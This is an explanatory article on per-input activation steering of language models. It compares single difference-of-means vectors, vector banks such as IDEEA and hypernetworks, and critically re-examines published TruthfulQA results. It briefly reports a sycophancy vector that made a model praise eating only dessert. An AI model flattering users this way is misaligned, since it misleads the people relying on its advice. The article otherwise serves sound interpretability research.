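# Steering vectors computed for each input: hypernetworks and vector banks

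## What a steering vector is and what it means to compute one per input

Steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model writes its answer, extra code adds a list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state. Depending on the vector, the model becomes more truthful, more flattering or more likely to refuse. Researchers usually compute one vector for a behaviour and use it for every input. Several research groups have since tried to compute or choose a vector for each input, because they think being truthful or safe requires different changes in different conversations.

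### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long, called the token's activation.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as reading the current activation, computing something from it and adding the result back. The running total is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model turns it into a probability for every possible next token. Within a layer, information passes between tokens only through the attention heads, which are small units working in parallel. Each head reads a compressed version of the stream and adds its own contribution.

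Information flows only forwards along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of two sentences, one about when a bar closes and one about a metal bar. The model cannot distinguish the two meanings at the word "bar", because the words that settle it come later. For the same reason, a method that depends on what a prompt is about usually reads the activation at the last token, the only position with access to the whole prompt.

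Steering puts one more term into the running total:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α, the steering strength, is a number the experimenter sets. The sum h + αv replaces h, and every later layer works from the new value, but the model's weights don't change. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away.

### The difference of means

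To find v, researchers usually start from contrastive pairs: two texts that differ in the target behaviour, one showing it and one not. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with yes as option A and no as option B. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept such changes, the positive text is the question followed by "A" and the negative text is the same question followed by "B". Subtracting the two activations at the answer letter cancels most of what the texts share. Averaging over N pairs gives

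v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations on the positive and negative text of a pair. This equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one, hence "difference of means". Strictly, the pairing is optional. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a large benchmark of steering methods, average over two unpaired sets of texts and subtract. Pairing does help to keep irrelevant differences out, though it can let in new ones. If the positive answer were always A, the vector would partly encode the letter A, which is why Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, shuffled the letters before extracting theirs.

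There is a precise sense in which the difference of means is the best single vector. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, ask which v brings each negative activation closest to its positive partner, measured by the average squared distance:

L(v) = E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = E[h⁺ − h⁻], the mean difference. The remaining error is the spread of the individual differences around their mean. If every pair differed by the same vector, this error would be zero and computing a vector per input would be pointless. The more the differences vary, the more a per-input vector could reduce the error. But some of the variation may be noise that no method could predict from the prompt, and moving an activation closer to its target does not guarantee a better answer.

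*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit of a single vector geometrically. Adding one vector moves every negative activation by the same amount, so the cloud they form keeps its shape. The shifted cloud can match the cloud of positive activations only if the two had the same shape to begin with, and activations for a single concept often form several clusters.

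### Two single-vector baselines

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a method from Panickssery and colleagues, takes the difference of means in the residual stream at one layer and adds it at every token after the user's prompt. They tried every layer and kept the one with the largest effect on held-out questions, which was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Making a vector took under five minutes on a single GPU.

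The effect can be large. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. On the same kind of test, adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. The sycophancy vector did affect free text. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model praised the idea with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. Larger multipliers made the writing worse, which limits how large α can be in practice.

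Inference-Time Intervention, or ITI, works on individual attention heads. Li and colleagues took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false and recorded each head's output at the last token. For every head they then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% on held-out pairs. ITI steers only the K heads with the most accurate probes and leaves the rest alone. For each layer the update is

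x ← x + Σ Qₕ(aₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

where x is the residual stream, aₕ is the output of head h, and Qₕ is the matrix that carries that output back into the stream. The unit vector θₕ points from the average false activation to the average true one, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and unselected heads get θₕ = 0. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15 for LLaMA-7B. Since Qₕ is a fixed matrix, all the added terms in a layer collapse into one constant vector, and they point out that one could write it permanently into the model's bias terms. So although ITI touches dozens of heads, it belongs with the single-vector methods: every input gets the same push.

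The strength α is not comparable between CAA and ITI. In CAA, α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between positive and negative examples, whereas in ITI α is measured in standard deviations. The name "ITI" also covers more than one direction. Li and colleagues tried both the probe's weights and the difference of means, and the difference of means scored higher on their main truthfulness measure (42.3% against 34.8%). Im and Li report weak results under the name ITI, but they used classifier weights and applied them to the residual stream, so we can infer little from their results about the version that uses selected heads and the difference of means.

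### What the vector may depend on

"Input-dependent" is ambiguous because an input has several parts. One is the steering request, a plain-language description of the wanted behaviour. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) pair a request to use C/C++ syntax with the prompt "Explain how to sort lists of numbers", and define the vector as a function of both. They also train a version that takes only the request as input, so it produces one vector per request, whatever the prompt. This is a quick way to make single vectors, but they are not input-specific by the definition used here.

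An input-specific vector is a steering vector that depends on the prompt. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025), which deals with models that take images as well as text, gives a clear case for using one. A safe reply to a question about committing a crime is a refusal, while a safe reply to a question about investments refers the person to a financial adviser. It is hard to see how a single direction could produce each reply when it is appropriate. Their method reads the prompt once, at its last token, to predict a vector, then adds that vector to every token of the answer.

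A vector can also depend on the current token's activation. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses a direction from the activation at the latest position, so the choice can change partway through an answer. That activation carries information from both the prompt and what the model has written so far, so this kind of dependence includes the previous one. Finally, a vector may depend on the user, for instance because one person wants brief answers and another wants long ones. Such a vector stays the same across all of that person's prompts, so it is closer to a single fixed vector than to one computed per input.

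### Direction and strength

A method can respond to the input without ever changing direction. Compare

h ← h + α(x)v  and  h ← h + αv(x)

where x is the input. In the first, v is fixed and only the strength varies, so the steered activation always lies somewhere on one line through h. In the second, the push itself can turn. A gate, meaning a rule that decides whether or how strongly to steer a given input, belongs to the first kind. Parekh and colleagues mention CAST, which scales its vector by how closely the input resembles a stored condition but keeps the direction static.

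Varying only the strength can still be worthwhile. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), a major limitation of CAA is that it doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. It adds the same amount of refusal whether the model was about to refuse the prompt or answer it. A gate can fix that, but it can't change one kind of response into another, such as a refusal into a referral to a financial adviser.

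Papers do not always distinguish methods that adapt a steering vector's direction to the input from methods that adapt only its strength. In a table of steering methods, *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) marks as "adaptive" any method whose effect depends on the current activation. One of these is ReFT-r1, the strongest steering method that Wu and colleagues tested. It multiplies a single learned direction by a number computed from the input, so only the strength adapts. When a network that outputs a whole vector beats a fixed vector in an experiment, the reason could be either the vector's length or its direction, because the network sets both.

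### Four designs

Most methods that do change the direction follow one of four designs:

- Pick from a bank: cluster the training activations, store a vector for each cluster, and use the stored vector that best fits the current activation, as Wang and colleagues do.
- Blend a bank: store cluster-level vectors in the same way but add a weighted average of them, with more weight on the clusters nearest the current activation, as Abdullaev and colleagues do.
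- Predict with a small network: train a network to map the activation at the prompt's last token to a steering vector, as Parekh and colleagues do with two layers.
- Generate with a hypernetwork: train a network whose output serves as parameters of another model, here a steering vector, and give it the written request and, in the prompt-aware versions, the prompt too, as Sun and colleagues do.

All four still make one addition, h + αv, at each place where they intervene. Jin and colleagues replace this addition with several small steps, each computed from the activation produced by the previous one. Ordinary steering is the special case in which every step is the same.

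### Two scores

Much of the evidence consists of two numbers. Both are needed because strong enough steering will put any topic into the text but ruin the writing.

Wu and colleagues deal with this in AxBench by having a second language model grade each steered answer three times: for how well it includes the requested concept, how well it follows the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. Each grade is 0, 1 or 2, and the score is their harmonic mean:

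score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer graded 2 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. A zero lowers the score much more, because a grade's reciprocal grows without limit as the grade approaches zero, so the score falls to zero. An answer graded 2, 2 and 0 therefore scores 0, while its ordinary average is 1.33.

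With grades this coarse, a single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Jørgensen and Hansen state that the benchmark takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers. Plain difference-of-means steering scored 0.178 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. An answer with no zero grades scores 1 or more, so at least 82% of the steered answers must have had a zero grade. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.731.

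The other score comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote to draw out common misconceptions. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. They therefore also grade whether an answer is informative. Later papers often multiply the two rates, which gives that model a score of 1 × 0 = 0.

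Wang and colleagues found that ITI raised the truthful rate of Llama 2 7B from 0.937 to 0.957 but lowered its informative rate from 0.630 to 0.549. The combined score fell from 0.567 to 0.509.

The table labels that combined score truth × info, but the values don't quite multiply. For the unsteered model, 0.937 × 0.630 is 0.590, and the table lists 0.567. The lower figure matches the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, which is a stricter test. A model that refused half the questions and gave confident falsehoods to the other half would score 0.25 if the two rates were multiplied, even though none of its answers would be both truthful and informative.

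## Testing whether one vector is enough

A vector bank or a trained network takes more data and tuning than a single vector, so it is worth checking first whether using a single vector is what limits the results. Most of this check needs only the contrastive pairs. The experimenter keeps the difference vector d = h⁺ − h⁻ for each pair and looks at how these vectors are spread around their mean v.

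### Comparing the difference vectors

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A pair's agreement is the cosine similarity between its d and the mean v. Comparing every d with every other d gives a table of pairwise similarities.

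Suppose half the prompts need a push of (2,0) and the other half need (0,2). The average is (1,1), which gives a prompt from the first half only half the push it needs, plus an equally large unwanted push along the second axis. Doubling α delivers the full push but also doubles the unwanted part, which leaves the activation as far from its target as it was without steering.

Now suppose the differences are (2,1) and (−2,1). Their average is (0,1), because the horizontal parts cancel. If different prompts need opposite horizontal pushes to show the behaviour, the single vector has lost the larger part of each push. But if the horizontal axis encodes whether the positive answer was A or B, researchers want this cancellation and shuffle the letters to produce it.

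The mean squared distance that remains after adding v is

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d‖² − ‖v‖²

so the single vector removes a share ‖v‖² / E‖d‖² of the original squared distance. This is 2/4, or half, in the first case and 1/5 in the second. The agreements are 0.71 and 0.45.

Sorting the pairwise table so that similar pairs are next to each other can show whether the differences fall into groups, which an average agreement can't. With many pairs of each kind from the second case, the sorted table has two square blocks of 1s along the diagonal and −0.6 everywhere else. If the differences scatter evenly around one direction, the values are roughly the same throughout the table. If the direction changes gradually from prompt to prompt, the values decrease with distance from the diagonal, and there is no natural number of clusters.

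Small samples inflate agreement because each difference is part of the mean it is compared with. For N orthogonal differences of equal length, agreement is 1/√N, which is 0.71 for two pairs and 0.32 for ten. Comparing each difference with the mean of the others removes this effect.

### What predicts failure

In 2024 Tan and colleagues showed how much the effect of a single vector varies between inputs. They computed CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets and steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question they measured how quickly the model's preference for the wanted answer over the unwanted one grew as the strength rose. On several datasets, steering shifted the model toward the unwanted answer for almost half of the inputs. Datasets that responded weakly often had two clusters of inputs, and in some of them steering had the opposite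 of the intended effect on one cluster.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was A and others when it was B, even though the letters were balanced. There was a similar bias between Yes and No. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues suggested that the model might represent an unsteerable behaviour as several separate behaviours, but left this for later work.

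Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training activations. He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 training pairs and 500 test prompts per dataset. Steering moved about a third of the test prompts the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher average agreement had larger steering effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way.

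Steering also tended to be more reliable when the positive and negative activations were better separated along the steering direction. Braun measured this separation by projecting the activations onto the line through their two means and dividing the gap between the means by the typical spread.

Too little data probably doesn't explain the failures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper from the same project, reports that vectors built from 5 to 30 pairs vary widely, while those built from 200 to 500 pairs have similarities above 0.99. With that much data, the mean is stable even where it steers badly.

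Braun's thesis reports the average length of a difference divided by the length of the mean, which is perhaps its most useful number. This ratio is near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. By the formula above, the mean can remove at most a quarter of the squared distance at a ratio of 2, and at most a sixteenth at a ratio of 4. So even behaviours that one vector steers well have widely scattered differences. A low agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for a behaviour known to steer well in the same model.

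Agreement can rank behaviours only if the prompt format also matches. Braun also built vectors from prompts that began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and had no filled-in answer. Vectors from only ten such pairs reached a similarity above 0.95 on most datasets, likely because the same two instructions appear in every pair, so much of the difference is shared whatever the question. Yet no format steered consistently better than the others, and across formats 29% to 43% of test prompts still moved the wrong way. Switching to a format with higher agreement therefore doesn't make a behaviour easier to steer.

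This evidence is correlational and comes from one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions, as Braun acknowledges. The size of the gap between positive and negative examples is a poor substitute for agreement. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in free text on Llama 3.1 8B and found a correlation of −0.045 between the gap and steering success. They describe the gap both as a distance between activations and as a difference in trait scores, which makes the result hard to interpret. Neither version accounts for spread, as Braun's separation measure does.

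A single vector can also fail because it is added at the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's output layer to activations partway through the network and measured how often this already gave the correct next token. The best score across layers predicted the steering effect with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, over 24 concepts and five models. In Gemma 2 2B, steering factual concepts had little effect at the middle layer but did work at late ones. These tasks all have one-token answers, so the measure may not work for behaviors like sycophancy. Still, an experimenter should search over layers and strengths before concluding that one vector is not enough.

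### Variation between questions and between wordings

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, where "rank-1 steering" means adding one direction. They argue that most apparent failures of a single vector happen because the search missed a vector that works. They studied 20 concepts, such as hedging, humour and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions. Combining each pair with 100 questions gave 500 difference vectors per layer.

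This grid separates two kinds of disagreement. Differences can disagree because the instructions have different wordings, or because the questions differ. Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as

G = γ / A

where A is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of difference vectors and γ is the average over those that share a question. A value well above 1 means that the wordings agree on a direction for each question, but this direction changes from question to question. Higher granularity went with lower best scores (correlation −0.46), where the score is the average of a 0–100 grade for the concept and one for coherence.

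The relationship is loose. On Gemma 3 27B, the concept with the highest granularity, a habit of citing media, reached 87.6, while apathy reached only 74.2 with a granularity of 0.82. Granularity can fall below 1 because two vectors that share a question always come from different wordings, while vectors from different questions sometimes share a wording. Bad wordings can therefore lower granularity and hide variation between questions.

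Robertson and colleagues also split the variation around the mean direction into parts. On average, the question accounted for 42%, the wording for 16%, and the particular combination of the two for 42%. The last part also includes any noise, since there is only one vector per combination. Noise also makes the question averages differ. If the entire combination part were noise, about 10 percentage points of the question's share would be noise too (0.42 × 99/396), leaving roughly 31%, which is still substantial.

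An input-specific method can use only the variation between questions, because when the model answers, the method has access to the user's prompt but not to the instruction used to build the vector. A block of similar questions is therefore a reason to consider several vectors. If the block consists of similar instruction wordings instead, that is a reason to clean the data.

Cleaning the data has mixed results. Robertson and colleagues averaged the differences for each wording over the 100 questions and compared the five averages in a 5 × 5 similarity table. At each layer, they kept the largest set of wordings in which every pair had a similarity above 0.7, and averaged only those. For "hallucinating", meaning confidently inventing facts, the filter nearly always removed the same two wordings on Gemma 2 2B, and the score rose by 3.19 points at the best setting. On Gemma 3 27B, the table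 also showed groups of similar wordings, but the outliers were different, and filtering lowered the score by 1.34 points.

The two figures aren't quite comparable. The loss is an average over runs with the same layer and strength for both vectors, and the gain on the smaller model was only 0.76 when measured that way. But the sign did change, so the table alone isn't enough to decide whether to filter. Robertson and colleagues add a pilot test of 10 matched runs, at layers where the filter removes something. They accept the filtered vector only if average coherence doesn't fall and the filtered vector's advantage grows with α. They accept it for 6 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. Apart from "hallucinating", the accepted cases gained between 0 and 1.6 points.

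Steering along the main axis on which the questions differ lost an average of 18.8 points across eight concepts. The axis might still help if a method picked the sign for each prompt. With (2,1) and (−2,1), for example, the main axis is horizontal, so pushing every prompt to the right would help half of them and harm the rest.

### Noise, a second behaviour or real structure

The differences may vary for three reasons. Accidental features of the texts may add noise. The dataset may mix in a second behaviour, such as a tendency to say yes. Or the same behaviour may need different steering vectors for different prompts, which is the only case where input-specific vectors can improve on a single vector.

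More data makes the average difference more stable but doesn't reduce the spread of the differences from individual pairs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that, with the concept examples fixed, the variance of a difference of means falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples. The variance of an average over N independent pairs falls at the same rate.

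An experimenter can use held-out pairs to test whether the clusters are more than noise. The experimenter clusters the training differences, computes each cluster's mean, and trains a classifier to predict the cluster from the prompt alone. The test is whether the predicted cluster's mean is closer than the overall mean to each held-out pair's difference d. Using d to choose the cluster would invalidate the test, because the nearest of several cluster means will often be close to d even in pure noise.

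If the differences are one common vector plus noise of variance σ², and the K clusters are equally large, the expected squared errors are

overall mean: σ²(1 + 1/N)  and  cluster mean: σ²(1 + K/N)

With 250 pairs and five clusters, these are 1.004σ² and 1.020σ², so clusters that reflect only noise should do slightly worse than the single vector. A clear improvement means that the prompt carries usable information about the direction. No improvement could mean that the prompt carries no such information or that the classifier is weak, but a method that relied on that classifier would gain nothing either way.

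Related texts must stay on the same side of the split. For example, in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) varied the stated costs of missed diagnoses and false alarms in prompts about 768 patients, and kept all of a patient's prompts in the same fold. They then projected held-out activations onto a difference-of-means direction and measured how often an example from one class scored above an example from the other. With a direction fitted to noise, this should happen about half the time.

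The same projection can test whether a direction carries over from one cluster to another. If the cluster vectors are compared directly, it helps to compute each one twice, from separate halves of its pairs. If the two vectors from the same cluster have a similarity of only 0.8, a similarity of 0.8 between vectors from different clusters is no evidence that the clusters differ.

A second behaviour and real structure both produce stable clusters, so geometry can't tell them apart. To do that, the experimenter has to steer held-out prompts from each cluster with each cluster's vector, and with the single vector as a baseline. If each vector works best on its own cluster's prompts, choosing the vector by input is worthwhile. Parekh and colleagues estimate the possible gain with oracle vectors, which use information unavailable in practice. If one vector mainly makes the model say yes to every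 prompt, the experimenter needs better data. If one vector beats the others on all the prompts, a single vector is enough, as researchers have found for refusal in several models.

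## Building a bank of vectors and picking one for each input

If a behaviour needs several directions, we can store a vector for each in a bank and choose one when a prompt arrives. However, the difference vectors exist only for training pairs. A new prompt produces an activation but no h⁺ and h⁻ to subtract, so we need a way to choose a stored vector using the activation alone.

### Clustering the differences

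In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an early bank for truthfulness. They used TruthfulQA, which lists several true and several false answers for each question. For each question and attention head, they averaged the head's final-token activations over the true answers and subtracted the average over the false ones. They then grouped these differences with K-means, which starts with randomly placed cluster centres, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points until nothing changes. With 408 training questions, they used three clusters.

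In a two-dimensional plot of six question categories, the differences for related categories, such as the two "confusion" categories, lay close together. But the "confusion" questions share an odd format (one describes a politician and ends "His name is Donald what?"), so some of the grouping may come from the format rather than the kind of falsehood.

The method doesn't pick a cluster. It adds every cluster's vector, each with its own weight:

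a ← a + α Σ (1 − p_c(a) + β) v_c

Here a is the head's activation, v_c is the vector for cluster c, and β is a constant. The probe trained on cluster c gives p_c(a), the probability that the activation comes from a true answer. A vector gets more weight when this probability is lower, and the direction of the combined vector can change as the weights change.

On LLaMA-7B, the combined truthfulness score was 23.1% without steering, 27.6% with a single vector and 42.3% with the full method. Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the input. When Wang, Chen and colleagues applied the three clusters' vectors at constant strength, the score was 40.4%, so making the weights depend on the activation added only 1.9 points. With constant weights, the three vectors add up to the same total for every prompt, so by the formula above this version is equivalent to a single vector. It may score higher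 than the original single vector because the total push is larger, or because 24 heads are selected separately for each cluster and more heads get steered.

*Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models* (2025) also clusters differences, here between prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and neutral prompts. It projects the new input's activation onto the cluster centres to form a vector.

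### Clustering the activations

IDEEA, Wang and colleagues' method for picking one vector from a bank, clusters the activations themselves, so a new activation can be compared directly with the stored cluster centres.

IDEEA collects activations and selects K attention heads in the same way as ITI. At each selected head, it runs K-means separately on the positive and negative activations, with n clusters for each. Wang and colleagues tried values of n from 2 to 6. They ran K-means from ten random starts and kept the tightest clustering.

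This leaves n negative centres and n positive centres, with nothing to indicate which belong together. IDEEA pairs them one to one, and each pair gives a vector from the negative centre to the positive one. Out of all possible pairings, it takes the one whose vectors v¹, …, vⁿ are most similar to each other:

maximise Σ (vⁱ · vʲ) / (‖vⁱ‖ ‖vʲ‖), summed over all pairs i < j

Suppose the negative centres are (0,0) and (4,0), and the positive centres are (1,3) and (6,2). There are two ways to pair them:

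- (0,0) with (1,3), and (4,0) with (6,2). The vectors are (1,3) and (2,2), with a cosine similarity of 0.89.
- (0,0) with (6,2), and (4,0) with (1,3). The vectors are (6,2) and (−3,3), with a cosine similarity of −0.45.

IDEEA keeps the first pairing, so the bank for this head contains (1,3) and (2,2).

There are n! pairings, which is only 720 for six clusters, so the experiments simply checked them all. For larger n this becomes impractical, as the task is a case of the quadratic assignment problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact algorithm. Wang and colleagues give a cheaper version that compares each vector with the mean direction v instead of with every other vector:

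maximise Σ (vⁱ · v) / (‖vⁱ‖ ‖v‖)

Each possible pair now has a score that doesn't depend on the other pairs, so the Hungarian algorithm can find the best assignment in time proportional to n³. This works because the average of the vectors is the average positive centre minus the average negative centre for every pairing, which is (1.5,2.5) in the example. The first pairing scores 1.95 on this measure and the second scores 1.00, so both versions agree here.

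Wang and colleagues equate this average with the ordinary difference of means. The two are exactly equal only if the clusters are the same size, because averaging the centres gives a small cluster as much weight as a large one.

Both objectives favour vectors that resemble each other, which pulls the bank towards a single vector and sometimes reduces it to one. In the previous section's example, some prompts need a push of (2,1) and others need (−2,1). Suppose the first kind starts at (0,0) and should end at (2,1), while the second starts at (2,0) and should end at (0,1). The correct pairing gives vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.6. Pairing each negative centre with the positive centre directly above it gives (0,1) twice, with a similarity of 1, so IDEEA would choose that pairing and store two copies of the single vector.

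Information in the training data could have prevented this mistake. TruthfulQA has true and false answers to the same questions, so one could count how many questions each negative cluster shares with each positive cluster. Clustering the two sides separately ignores these pairs, but it also lets the method work on data with no natural pairs.

### Choosing a vector for each token

Wang and colleagues test two rules for choosing a vector from each selected head's own bank at every token the model generates.

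The nearest-cluster rule finds the centre closest to the current activation a, searching the positive and negative centres together, and uses the vector that belongs to that centre. The least-perpendicular rule, which they call min-perp, splits each stored vector into a part along a and a part at right angles to it, and picks the vector whose right-angled part is shortest:

v* = argmin ‖v − ((v · a) / (a · a)) a‖

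The reasoning is that an activation's direction carries much of its meaning, so the push should turn it as little as possible.

The two rules can pick different vectors. For the activation (0.5,0.5) in the four-centre example, the nearest centre is (0,0), so the nearest-cluster rule picks (1,3). The least-perpendicular rule picks (2,2), which is parallel to the activation and so has no perpendicular part. Adding the whole vector would move the activation to (1.5,3.5) under the first rule, close to the positive centre (1,3). Under the second rule, it would move the activation to (2.5,2.5), which is in the same direction as before but isn't very near either positive centre. In practice, IDEEA scales the push as ITI does.

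The least-perpendicular rule has two problems that the nearest-cluster rule avoids. First, its choice depends on where the origin is. If all the centres and the activation moved up by 10, the stored vectors would stay the same, but the rule would switch from (2,2) to (1,3). Second, as written, it counts a vector pointing opposite to the activation as a perfect match, because that vector has no perpendicular part either.

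Neither rule includes a gate, so an activation at (6,2), already at the centre of a positive cluster, still gets the push (2,2) under the nearest-cluster rule. Each head's vector is also picked separately, so a prompt doesn't belong to one cluster overall. With 64 heads and five vectors at each, there are 5⁶⁴ possible combinations, and it would be difficult to describe what kind of truthfulness a given prompt receives.

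### Results on TruthfulQA

Wang and colleagues tested IDEEA on six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They built the banks from half of the TruthfulQA questions and divided the other half into five parts. They chose the settings on four parts, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

The strongest competitor was SEA, from *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024). SEA multiplies the activation h by a matrix P instead of adding a vector. P is the sum of two projections, one that keeps the directions most associated with positive examples and one that removes those most associated with negative examples. Wang and colleagues class SEA as input-independent because P is the same for every input. But the change SEA makes, Ph − h, depends on h and can point in different directions for different prompts. So a win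 for SEA isn't evidence that a single vector is enough.

The table gives the combined truthfulness score, with the best result for each model in bold.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA, least perpendicular | IDEEA, nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.757 | **0.873** | 0.785 | 0.727 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.747 | **0.835** | 0.792 | 0.823 |
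| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.798 | **0.841** |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.727 | **0.815** | 0.729 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.749 | **0.795** |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.294 | 0.271 | **0.572** | 0.491 |

The nearest-cluster scores are inferred from the average gain and the ablation gaps that Wang and colleagues report. When they instead chose the settings using the whole evaluation set, the nearest-cluster rule scored slightly higher on Llama 3 8B (0.747) and Gemma 2 2B (0.529).

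One of the two IDEEA rules scores highest on four of the six models, and SEA does on the other two. Wang and colleagues report average gains over the unsteered model of 34.2% for the least-perpendicular rule, 28.5% for nearest-cluster and 17.4% for SEA, and describe their gain as roughly double that of the strongest baseline. These averages depend heavily on Gemma 2 2B, whose unsteered score was so low that the least-perpendicular rule roughly doubled it. On Mistral, the gain was about 3%, smaller than the variation between the five parts. Without Gemma 2 2B, SEA has the higher average gain, at 21.4% compared with 19.9% for the least-perpendicular rule.

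The abstract gives a different figure, an average improvement of 9.9% over the best input-independent baseline. Reproducing that figure requires leaving SEA out of the baselines and using whichever IDEEA rule did better on each model. Including SEA lowers the average improvement to about 5%.

ITI is the fairest baseline for testing whether choosing a vector for each input helps. It selects heads in the same way and its strength was chosen from the same range, but it uses only one vector per head. The nearest-cluster rule beats ITI on all six models, by 0.218 on Llama 2, where ITI did worse than no steering, and by 0.025 to 0.071 on the others. The least-perpendicular rule does worse than ITI on Mistral and Gemma 2 9B.

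IDEEA also had five times as many settings to choose from as ITI, which has no cluster count to tune. The nearest-cluster rule probably does help, but on most models it helps much less than the headline averages suggest. On Llama 2, CAA's single vector in the residual stream beat it.

### Where the gains come from

IDEEA mainly made answers more informative on the models that improved most. With the least-perpendicular rule, Llama 2's truthful rate fell slightly, from 0.937 to 0.929, while its informative rate rose from 0.630 to 0.848. Gemma 2 2B's truthful rate rose from 0.886 to 0.937, but its informative rate rose much more, from 0.392 to 0.630. Mistral was already informative 96% of the time, so it had little room to improve in this way.

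The benchmark's usual prompt encourages uninformative answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues print its six worked examples in full, and the answer in one is "I have no comment".

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can be truthful in several ways, such as by making confident statements, hedging carefully or refusing to answer. They think a single vector pushes the model towards whichever of these it produces most easily, often a refusal in chat models. A vector chosen to fit the current activation would keep the answer closer to the question.

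Their counts for Llama 2 only partly support this:

| Llama 2 7B | Uninformative answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.0% | 36.5% |
| ITI | 45.1% | 30.6% |
| CAA | 17.0% | 15.4% |
| SEA | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| IDEEA, least perpendicular | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| IDEEA, nearest cluster | 19.8% | 14.4% |

Both IDEEA rules reduce refusals a lot. On Llama 2, refusals also fell under ITI, from 36.5% to 30.6% by Wang and colleagues' own count, although they write that refusals rose. The share of answers that were uninformative but not refusals rose instead. On Llama 3, too, ITI cut refusals from 18.7% to 0.3% while uninformative answers rose from 20.8% to 27.6%. Perhaps these answers were vague, or evasive in a way that the refusal count missed. Either way, an increase in refusals doesn't explain ITI's poor result on Llama 2. CAA also more than halved refusals with a single vector, so a large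 reduction doesn't require choosing a vector for each input.

As further evidence, Wang and colleagues plot the activations of one Llama 2 attention head in two dimensions. ITI moves the whole negative cloud onto one part of the positive cloud, while using two clusters with separate vectors covers more of it. Plots for the other models show the same pattern. However, Wang and colleagues chose the heads for these additional plots by how much better the clustered version matched the positive cloud, so the plots show the best cases rather than typical ones.

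### Cluster counts and matching

On Llama 2, both IDEEA rules did best with five or six clusters, and both beat ITI with every number of clusters, though ITI did so badly on this model that beating it means little. Wang and colleagues say the other models follow the same pattern, with gains that grow with the number of clusters and then level off. But when they picked the best settings on the whole evaluation set, eight of the twelve combinations of model and rule used only two or three clusters.

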